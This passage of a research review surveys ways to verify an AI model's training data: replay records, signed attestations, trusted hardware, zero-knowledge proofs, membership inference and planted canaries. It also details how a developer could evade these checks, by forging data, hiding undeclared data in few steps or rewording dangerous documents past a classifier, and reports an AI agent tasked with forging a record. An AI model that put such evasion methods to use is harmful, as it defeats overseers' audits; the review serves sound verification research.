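How serious this is depends on how the errors from forgery compare with those from honest re-runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both on four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. At standard 32-bit precision, honest re-runs on the same chip differed from the recorded weights by a distance of about one millionth or less. When forgers had to replace every example in a batch, the known forging methods produced errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest error. A verifier who had measured the honest error would easily detect such forgeries.

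The gap is narrower under conditions closer to frontier training. Large runs often use low-precision number formats to save time, and in one of these, bfloat16, honest errors were up to 1,000 times larger than at 32 bits. The error from forging a whole batch was then only about 100 times the honest error. When the forger had to replace only one example in a batch of 100, some forgeries had errors as small as those of an honest re-run. But the results varied widely during training, and a forger has to replace a document at every step where it appears.

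Differences in hardware make the tolerance harder to set. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier using one type of Nvidia chip sees errors of 10^−8 and sets that as the limit. An honest developer who trained on another type could be off by 10^−6 and fail. If the verifier relaxes the limit by a factor of 100, some forgeries may pass.

Other researchers, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, argue that a verifier should accept no error. Training can be exactly repeatable with the original chips, software and seeds, and these researchers proved that the known forging methods cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on the same type of chip after turning off a feature that picks the fastest way to do each calculation. But they consider requiring zero error unrealistic in general, because verifiers often lack the original hardware. A regulation or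 treaty could remove that obstacle by requiring repeatable training and a supply of matching chips for the verifier, although training would be somewhat slower.

Exact forgeries may exist that the known methods cannot find. For a simple type of network, Suliman and colleagues proved that no two different examples, each used alone, produce exactly the same change to the network. Exact matches can exist between larger batches, and there are infinitely many if the examples can contain any numbers. The matches they constructed were not valid images, and they conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

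Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, treat each example as a point in a space of *d* dimensions and ask how much of that space could imitate a given example within a tolerance ε. Under certain assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *r* is a number smaller than *d* that depends on the model. If *d* were 22 and *r* were 2, a tolerance ten times stricter would cut the upper limit on the volume by a factor of ten billion. Dixit and colleagues infer that forged examples would have to look so unusual that statistical tests could find them. The result shows that nobody will find a forgery by chance, but it is less reassuring about a forger who searches for one. The measurements by Suliman and colleagues are more direct evidence about that case.

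The seed scheme of Choi and colleagues avoids much of this dispute, because replacing a document after training also changes the data order that the verifier expects. Forging is therefore mainly a problem for models whose developers did not fix the data order in advance, including models that already exist.

### Training Witnesses

A more recent method records every step and carries out the replay during training, on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published it in September 2026 to help researchers trust one another's results, and they also run a public leaderboard for training runs checked in this way. For each step, an attached program does the following:

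1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a fingerprint of the optimiser state (running figures that the training program uses to calculate the next change) and a hash of the batch.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimiser state.
3. It makes a random draw based on everything recorded so far. In the tests, the draw selected 1% of steps.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program repeats it with the declared training code and compares the results.
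5. It signs the entry with a key that it uses only once, and links the entry to the one before.

The fingerprints commit the developer to the result of the step before the draw takes place. The verifier checks the signatures and the draws, confirms that each step begins with the weights the previous step produced, and looks for the final model's fingerprint in the record. It does not re-run any training. The program also records the training code in a fixed form and measures its size, to prevent a developer from hiding a dataset inside the code.

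Saving a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow, so the method computes a quick projection instead. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random table with far fewer columns, which leaves a much smaller set of numbers to hash. A change to the weights can leave these numbers the same, but only if it alters many weights. If the projection reduces a row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers, a change to that row must alter at least 21 weights for the projection to miss it. This makes a hidden change more likely to show up when the program repeats a step and spot-checks an individual weight.

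Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two chips, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full training run. If the same overhead applied to Llama 3.1 405B, training would take 81 days instead of 68, a considerable delay for a company racing its competitors.

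In other tests, Liu and Sharma added, swapped or removed training data. Replaying 1% of steps detected the false record almost every time, at every amount that earlier research suggests would be enough to poison a model. It also worked for added data, which the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect. But Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run, so it affected many steps.

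The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of affected steps. Suppose a developer trains on 16 million tokens per step and includes one billion undeclared tokens. If these fill whole batches, they take up about 63 steps. Each step has a 99% chance of escaping replay, so the chance that all 63 escape is 0.99^63, or about 53%, and the verifier catches the developer about 47% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching the developer, the verifier would have to replay nearly 5% of all steps.

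| Undeclared data | Steps affected | Chance of detection with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million tokens | 1 | 1% |
| 1 billion tokens | 63 | 47% |
| 4.8 billion tokens | 299 | 95% |

In a run the size of Llama 3.1's, these additions would all be too small to show up in chip-hours. A 47% chance of detection might well deter a company that faces a large fine, though perhaps not a government that expects a military advantage. A small set of dangerous documents could fit into a single batch, in which case the chance of detection would be only 1%. Repeating the documents in later batches, so that the model learns them better, would give the verifier more chances to detect them.

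These figures are the best case, because they assume that replay always recognises a bad step. Liu and Sharma prove a much weaker guarantee that also covers changes designed to escape the projection. For a model with 2 billion weights and a projection that keeps 20 numbers per row, it guarantees only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of detecting each bad step. Nobody has shown that a developer could push the detection rate close to that minimum. When Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights on chosen texts without disturbing the projection, the projection still exposed every altered model they reported.

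The program stores a hash of every sequence of tokens above a minimum length, so someone with a suspicious passage can also hash it and search the record for a match. Inclusion queries check whether the model trained on the passage, and exclusion queries are meant to provide evidence that it did not, for example when the passage is part of a test. Liu and Sharma offer both kinds when the developer publishes the training data as well as the weights, but only inclusion queries when it publishes the weights alone. The hashes match exact sequences of tokens, so an exclusion query cannot show whether the model trained on a paraphrase or a translation.

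The record does not show how the starting weights were produced. Liu and Sharma allow any starting weights so that the method also works for fine-tuning, and they assume that the verifier can inspect them. But a developer could declare as its starting point a model it had already trained on other data, and inspection might not reveal this. For a model trained from scratch, deriving the starting weights from a seed, as in the scheme of Choi and colleagues, would solve this problem. A fine-tuned model would need a record for the model it started from.

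The method also depends on the program that keeps the record. It runs on a machine that the developer controls, and its code is scrambled to keep the developer from reading the secret keys or altering the checks. If the developer did either, it could sign a false record, and the detection rates would no longer hold. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the developer can do neither, and they do not claim that the scrambling is fully secure. They gave an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and told it to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but a frontier developer or an intelligence agency could spend months on the problem. They did not commission a full professional security audit. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly to replace the scrambled code, but they chose the scrambled code because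 it is faster.

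## Proving facts about training data without revealing it

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the training data, or at least a trusted computer that can read it. Developers have good reasons to refuse this access. Choosing and filtering data is expensive, and a competitor who saw the result could copy it. Some datasets contain personal information, such as health and tax records. A government that trained a model on classified documents could not let a rival's inspectors read them. Baker and colleagues treat the theft of data, code and models as a central risk of any verification scheme between states.

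A developer can offer evidence about its training data while keeping the data private. It can sign a record of how it trained the model, train on hardware that certifies what data it processed, or give a mathematical proof that doesn't reveal the data. These options differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust.

### Signed records

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and has not changed since it was signed. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that developers sign a list of claims about each training run: the versions and hashes of the datasets, how the developer sampled from them, the code, the settings, the type of chip and a hash of the logs. The signature also covers a hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the record to a different model. Before an organisation used a model,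 an automatic gate would check the record and admit, quarantine or block the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they concede that it depends on developers adopting signed records and may not detect a subtle backdoor.

A signed record, like a commitment, can name a false dataset, because a signature shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. The record would still have some value, because the developer could not quietly change its account if a whistleblower later produced the real data.

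One remedy is to have a third party write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. A customer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an "AI bill of materials", a standard list of what went into the model. In tests, it detected unauthorised changes to any of the files and added negligible computing time. But customers cannot run their own code on it, since that code could falsify the record, and the prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. A frontier developer would have to hand over its training to that agency, which is a lot to ask of a company that guards its training code as closely as its data.

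Even an honest record may identify a dataset without describing its contents. Researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public image dataset that many developers had used. A signed record with the correct hash of LAION-5B would not have revealed those images.

Signatures can also help establish where data came from. Some cameras sign each photograph as they take it, but cropping or resizing it breaks the link to the original signature. The editing software can sign the new version, but then the verifier has to trust the software. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), existing systems cannot fully verify the stage in which developers turn raw material into a training set. For Olmo 3, this stage reduced 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

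### Confidential computing

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip hashes the program running there and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. A verifier can then check which program produced a result without seeing the data it used.

Baker and colleagues describe two uses for this. A developer's chips could sign certificates stating that particular code and data produced a particular model. The two sides could also agree on a test program, run it on the secret data and release only a "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The same arrangement could search a company's training data for viral genomes.

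Training a large model this way requires suitable AI chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) reports that only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully protect both the main processor and the AI chips. H100s must encrypt data as it moves in and out, which slows training considerably, and older chips such as the A100 have no such protection.

Ge and colleagues therefore use the protected area of an ordinary processor to supervise unprotected AI chips. The AI chips do the heavy calculations, and the processor repeats a random sample of them. Training language models this way took 4.4–14.9% longer than unverified training, whereas training entirely inside the processor took eight to nine times as long. They designed the method to check whether developers add random noise during training, as a privacy rule requires. They accept that a few false steps may go undetected,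 because in their experiments a developer gained little from breaking the rule in fewer than 50 steps. Missing a few steps would matter more under a ban on dangerous documents, because the documents might all fit into one step.

The verifier also has to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are trustworthy. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Between the United States and China, one side may also have designed or made the chips, which gives the other side another reason to distrust them. Confidential computing therefore suits a regulator checking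 a domestic company better than a treaty between rivals, at least until both sides can inspect the hardware.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either the developer or the chip. It lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and leaves almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. For training, the statement might be "these hidden weights are the result of running this procedure on the dataset behind this hash".

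Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Recalculating *C* takes about *n*³ multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

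This takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *n* is 16,384, as in parts of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5,500 times fewer than recomputing *C* would take. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Practical proof systems apply related random tests to numbers that the developer has committed to but not revealed.

The test works for exact arithmetic, but AI chips round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An honest developer could therefore fail the test. Most proof systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and calculating with remainders after division by a large prime, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips normally perform.

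Once a developer has linked a dataset to a model in this way, it can answer questions about both. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later proves its answers to an auditor's queries. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding quotas, so that a proof would also show how much of the training came from each declared source. The source labels still have to be correct, since no calculation on a document can establish who wrote it.

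The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proofs. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved full training steps for an image network with 10 million parameters in less than a second each. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) took 70.1 seconds per step for a 12-million-parameter recurrent network, an older type of language model. A verifier can check its 165-kilobyte proof in 20 milliseconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares systems for much larger models, such as VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

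| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A full training step | 10 million | Under 1 second | Sun and colleagues |
| SUMMER | A full training step | 12 million | 70 seconds | Li and Fan |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Running a model on 2,048 tokens, without training | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

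These times come from different hardware and different kinds of model, so they can't be used to rank the systems. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps. One reason is that a proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For a single step on a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on one chip only by handling the layers one at a time. The proofs also use larger numbers, often 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16.

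According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), Baker and colleagues cite an overhead of about 500,000 times the training compute for zero-knowledge proofs of frontier training. Pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took about 26.6 million chip-hours. With an overhead of 1,000 times, proving that run would occupy all of the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, for 55 days. With an overhead of 500,000 times, it would occupy them for 76 years.

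Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid proving every step of training by proving only how well the finished model scores. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. An auditor could use this to look for signs that the model had memorised a particular text, but the proof does not establish what the developer trained on.

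Even when a proof covers every step of training, a developer who chooses the random seed can bias the model while following the declared procedure perfectly, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Deriving the seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do, would limit this freedom. *Optimum Vicinity* instead proposes proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, but that works only for simpler models with a well-defined best solution, not for large neural networks.

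### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overhead comes from trying to prove everything, and from doing so in the wrong kind of arithmetic. Their design proves a random sample of the calculations as the AI chips performed them, including the rounding. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the model's architecture and training procedure.
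2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
3. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results in each layer at every step. Separate devices, owned by the auditor, hash the traffic between machines.
4. Once the record is final, the auditor reveals a random number that it had committed to in advance. This number determines which steps and values to check. The developer recalculates them and proves that they match the specification, the hashes and the recorded traffic.

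The auditor does not see the documents, the weights or the architecture. The developer uses a Merkle tree to prove that a document belongs to the dataset. The tree combines the documents' hashes in pairs until one hash remains, which the developer publishes. For a dataset of 9.7 billion documents, a chain of 34 hashes links any document to the published hash.

Sampling makes the proofs affordable. For a typical matrix multiplication, the developer proves that 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result are correct. If 1% of all entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. Proving one complete training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would still take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, so most checks would cover only a small part of a step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a mix of about 10,600 checks would cost $326,000, or 0.3%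 of a $100 million training budget.

They estimate that the whole scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training. If the increase were all in training time, Llama 3.1's 68 days of training would become 69 to 75, compared with the 81 days implied by the highest overhead measured for Training Witnesses. Most of the increase comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The rest is an estimate. The measurement leaves out a common way of splitting each matrix multiplication between the chips in a machine. Making this method repeatable with existing software reduces the speed of communication between the chips by 64–89%. They propose to write faster software.

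Random checks are good at catching large additions to the data, but they can miss small ones. If a developer trained on 10% more data than it declared, 49 checks of the input data would have a 99% chance of exposing the extra data. In a run of 975,000 steps like Llama 3.1's, a billion undeclared tokens would fill 63 steps, and checking 1,000 random steps would have a 6% chance of hitting one of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that a single, carefully chosen false step would probably go undetected.

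They expect to need about 36 months, until mid-2029, to build a working proof of concept, and they list thirteen open problems. One is distinguishing tampering from ordinary hardware errors, since a training run the size of Llama 3.1's might have 100 to 1,000 such errors. The design also doesn't yet cover training spread over several data centres, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. With mixture-of-experts models, the developer would also have to commit to which weights the model used for each token. In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to the data in advance because it doesn't exist yet. Omitting mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning is serious because many recent frontier models use both.

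The paper calls proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight, its highest risk. In one place, it states that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million or more parameters. That is wrong, because zkDL and SUMMER prove backpropagation for models with 10 million and 12 million parameters, respectively. The paper's own review of earlier work mentions that zkDL handles models with tens of millions. Elsewhere, the paper makes a narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full large language model in the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips use. Neither system contradicts this, since both use whole-number approximations and neither covers a modern large language model. If this narrower gap proved impossible to close, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign the scheme.

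### Proving a limit on flagged documents

The blueprint also lets a developer promise something about what the data contains and prove that it kept the promise. In the paper's example, the developer promises that a public classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, flags less than a certain share of the dataset. The developer commits to the dataset, the classifier and the limit before training. The auditor then picks random documents, and for each one the developer proves that it belongs to the dataset and proves whether the classifier flags it. The auditor learns how many of these documents were flagged without reading any of them.

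The share in the sample will differ somewhat from the share in the whole dataset. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much. For *n* random documents, the chance that the two shares differ by *e* or more is at most 2 × exp(−2*ne*²). If the auditor will accept a chance *d* of such an error, the number of documents it needs is

*n* = ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²)

For an error of 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, *e* is 0.001 and *d* is 0.01. The auditor must sample ln(200)/0.000002, or about 2.65 million, documents. Halving the permitted error quadruples the sample size.

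| Permitted error | Documents needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 26,500 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.65 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | 265 million |

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true share is, so it requires more documents than necessary when flagged documents are very rare. If the classifier flags nothing in a sample of about 4,600 documents, the auditor can be 99% confident that the share is below 0.1%, by the same reasoning as for random checks on chips. In practice a classifier will flag some harmless documents by mistake, so the auditor will usually have to estimate the flagged share rather than rely on a sample with no flags.

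Proving 2.65 million classifications looks feasible with existing methods. At zkLLM's speed, proving them for a 13-billion-parameter classifier that reads 2,048 tokens from each document would take about 590,000 A100-hours. That is about 2% of the chip-hours used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, though on a slower chip, and a smaller classifier would need far fewer. Developers could therefore prove claims about a committed dataset well before they can prove a whole training run.

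Such a claim would be useful for rules about the overall make-up of a dataset, such as a limit on the share of biology papers, but it offers little protection against a small dangerous collection. In the Olmo 3 pool of 9.7 billion documents, 0.1% is 9.7 million documents. Even if the classifier flagged nothing in a sample of 2.65 million, the auditor could not rule out, at 99% confidence, that the pool contained around 17,000 documents the classifier would flag. The result also depends on how reliable the classifier is. Because the classifier is public, a developer could reword dangerous documents until they passed.

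A proof about the committed dataset also means little if the developer trained on something else. To rule this out, the blueprint relies on the devices that record traffic between machines, which give the auditor independent evidence of what the machines exchanged and a way to count the training steps. Otherwise, every hash in the record would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent account of a training run that never took place. The auditor would have to install these devices throughout the data centre, and each would need to hash at least 400 gigabits of traffic per second. Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified device that can do this, and matching the recorded traffic to the numbers in the training run is another of the thirteen open problems. As a temporary substitute, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest network cards that sign their own records. These are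 easier to install but also easier for a well-funded opponent to subvert.

The devices would not detect a second training run in a data centre where the auditor had not installed them. To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to know where the developer's chips are and what they are running, so even a proof about the data alone depends on oversight of compute.

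## Inferring the training data from the finished model

Training records, secure chips and cryptographic proofs all require the developer to cooperate before or during training. Many models already exist without such evidence, and a developer with something to hide can refuse to produce it. The verifier then has only the finished model to examine, which tends to predict a text slightly better if it was in the training data.

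Statistical tests that look for this trace are called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied them as a threat to privacy, since anyone who can tell that a hospital's model trained on your record knows that you were a patient. This is why researchers call the tests "attacks". For a language model, a typical test works as follows:

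1. The verifier runs the text through the model and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average logarithm of these probabilities is the text's raw score. A company that offers its model only as an online service can withhold these probabilities.
2. The verifier corrects for difficulty, because a nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a tax code whether or not the model has seen it. Some tests use the size of the text after ordinary file compression, and others look only at the tokens the model found least likely. Stronger tests subtract the score from a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the text.
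3. The verifier scores other texts that the model is known not to have seen, and sets a threshold that only a few of them, say 1%, exceed.
4. If the text in question scores above the threshold, the verifier concludes that it was in the training data.

The 1% is the false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of real training texts that the test catches. Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for judging tests by their true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because a test can score well on average without identifying any training text with confidence.

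### Why early results were too good

The first tests on large language models seemed to work well. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) re-examined one benchmark, WikiMIA, which used old Wikipedia passages as training texts and passages written after the models' training as unseen ones. A leading test had an AUC of about 0.7 on it. But newer articles describe newer events, so a test could separate the two groups by date alone. On Wikipedia passages split at random between training and held-out data, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. Maini and colleagues then replaced WikiMIA's training texts with old passages that were also absent from the training data, and the AUC was 0.7 again.

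Other researchers beat the published tests on several benchmarks with classifiers that had no access to the model, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately mismatching the two groups changed a test's AUC by up to 0.42.

Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular document find little to detect when the seen and unseen documents come from a random split of the same dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a study of the Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, in which such tests performed barely better than chance. The study attributed this to the size of the dataset, most of which the models saw about once, and to near-copies that blur the line between seen and unseen text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from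 a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a light paraphrase can preserve sensitive information while no longer matching the original, so correctly determining whether a particular document was used may not tell a regulator what they need to know.

### What the strongest tests can detect

Those results left open whether the tests were weak or training had left too little trace to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They compared each target model with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the available texts. When the models trained on their data once, as is common in large runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Of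 the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently in one model, 287 had not been in its training data. Texts were easier to detect when models trained on them repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

No verifier could get enough compute to do this for a frontier model. Training 128 reference models the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3.4 billion chip-hours, which would occupy all of the world's AI chips for a week. The verifier would also need the developer's dataset, or something very close to it.

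Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests that needed less compute on the OLMo 2 models, matching texts used in training with texts that were not, by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. Two tests reached the best average AUC, 0.68, and one of them, the comparison with file compression, was among the simplest. Scores improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material.

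Banaei and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled experiment. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training with the chosen documents inserted. The Allen Institute had published the model from the original run, which gave them an almost perfect comparison, since it was trained in the same order without those documents. Inserting a document once raised the probability the model gave each correct token in it by about 2% on average. But the effect varied so much between documents that it rarely showed whether a particular one had been inserted.

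| Reference model available to the verifier | AUC | Training documents caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same run without the documents | 0.778 | 8.8% |
| The same data and settings in another order | 0.725 | 8.1% |
| The published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.562 | 2.0% |
| None (best test) | 0.566 | 1.6% |

Suppose a verifier screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. Even with the ideal reference model, the test would flag about 18 of those 200, along with 998 documents that were not in the training data.

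Some documents are easier to detect. With a simpler score and a threshold set for their type, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the last two figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. After ordinary post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. But the effect was only about a third as large when the format changed, with the model trained on a paper's source code and tested on text taken from the PDF.

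Testing whether a text was used in fine-tuning takes less computation, because the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) needs one pass through each of the two models per text, compared with about 42 and 101 passes for two earlier methods. The method is useful when a developer has adapted a published model, but the developer of a closed model does not have to release the earlier version.

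### The missing comparison

A verifier who accuses a company of training on a particular text needs to know the test's false positive rate. This is the chance that the company's model would still have scored above the test's threshold if it had been trained without that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can know this rate for a commercial model, because measuring it would mean retraining the model, probably many times, on a dataset that outsiders do not have. Existing tests instead measure how one model scores other texts, which can give a very different rate.

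Zhang and colleagues reject the usual substitutes. Texts written after training differ in date from the texts being tested. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source much earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. An author's unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the published version, and publication also changes other text on the internet. If J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia contains so much about Harry Potter.

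Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests they studied often flagged unseen examples as training data when those examples resembled a training example. An accused company could demonstrate this in court.

In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training one model on scientific papers made it better than a second model at predicting other papers that neither had trained on. This improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper. A company that had lawfully trained a model on thousands of virology papers might therefore appear to have trained it on a forbidden one.

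I would not conclude that the tests are useless to an investigator, who may only need a reason to ask for records.

### Testing a whole collection

The trace of one document is faint, but averaging over many documents cancels much of the noise. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221 (in units of log-probability per token), with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The average over *n* pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0309/√*n*, which is 0.0086 for 13 pairs. The expected difference is 2.6 times that, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at a 5% false positive rate. Lowering the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would take a little over 30 pairs. With only the earlier published checkpoint as a reference, the verifier needs 87 pairs even at the 5% rate.

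Maini and colleagues had turned this idea into a procedure called dataset inference. An author supplies published texts and comparable unpublished ones, and a neutral party divides each group in two. The neutral party uses the first halves to learn which membership tests work on this kind of writing, combines those tests into one score, and checks whether the scores of the remaining published and unpublished texts differ by more than chance would explain. With 1,000 passages, the procedure recognised the training data in every part of the Pile, a public dataset, and produced no false positives on held-out data. The significance threshold was a lenient 0.1.

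Dataset inference still depends on a fair comparison group, and adding more documents does not fix a bad one. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not been trained on with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

### Planted markers

A publisher can avoid this problem by creating the comparison group before the text goes online. It generates several random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the document, for instance in web page code that readers do not see. Such strings are called canaries or copyright traps, the latter after the fictitious streets that mapmakers added to catch copyists.

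Suppose a publisher draws up 1,000 strings and publishes one. When a new model appears, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by how likely the model finds them. If the model did not train on the published string, the lottery cannot have influenced the ranking. Some string has to come first, and the chance that it is the one drawn is 1 in 1,000. If the publisher treats first place as proof of training, the false positive rate is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally, for *N* strings and a rule that accepts any of the top *k* places,

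false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else was in its training data. If 1,000 publishers each used one marker to test a model that wasn't trained on their text, about one of them would be expected to conclude wrongly that it was. It may therefore be necessary to require that two independent markers both come first, which would reduce the false positive rate to one in a million.

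The calculation holds only if the draw was random and did not affect the training data in any other way. The publisher should also commit to the list and the draw in advance, since otherwise it could later invent 999 strings to which the model assigns low probability. A marker also doesn't show how the developer obtained the text, which may have come from someone who had copied the page.

A low false positive rate does not guarantee that the test will catch anyone. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted strings in books and added the books to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Strings of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, while short and medium-length strings repeated 100 times were undetectable. The 1,000 repetitions total 100,000 tokens, about as many as the average book in the experiment. Developers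 also routinely delete repeated text, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting many slightly different versions of a string.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that producers of especially dangerous data should plant markers in it to detect unauthorised use. This could work against a developer who is careless about its sources, but one who knows the data is forbidden has good reason to search for odd strings and remove them.

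Some datasets already contain usable markers. Code and online discussions are full of random strings in known formats, such as file hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) generated 127 false strings for each real one and tested whether models ranked the real ones unusually high. With 100 real strings per dataset, they correctly identified every training set tested, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and flagged none of the held-out sets. Because these strings are already in the data, the method can be used on existing models. A real hash may appear on several websites, though, so the verifier also has to rule out other sources.

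### Extracting memorised passages

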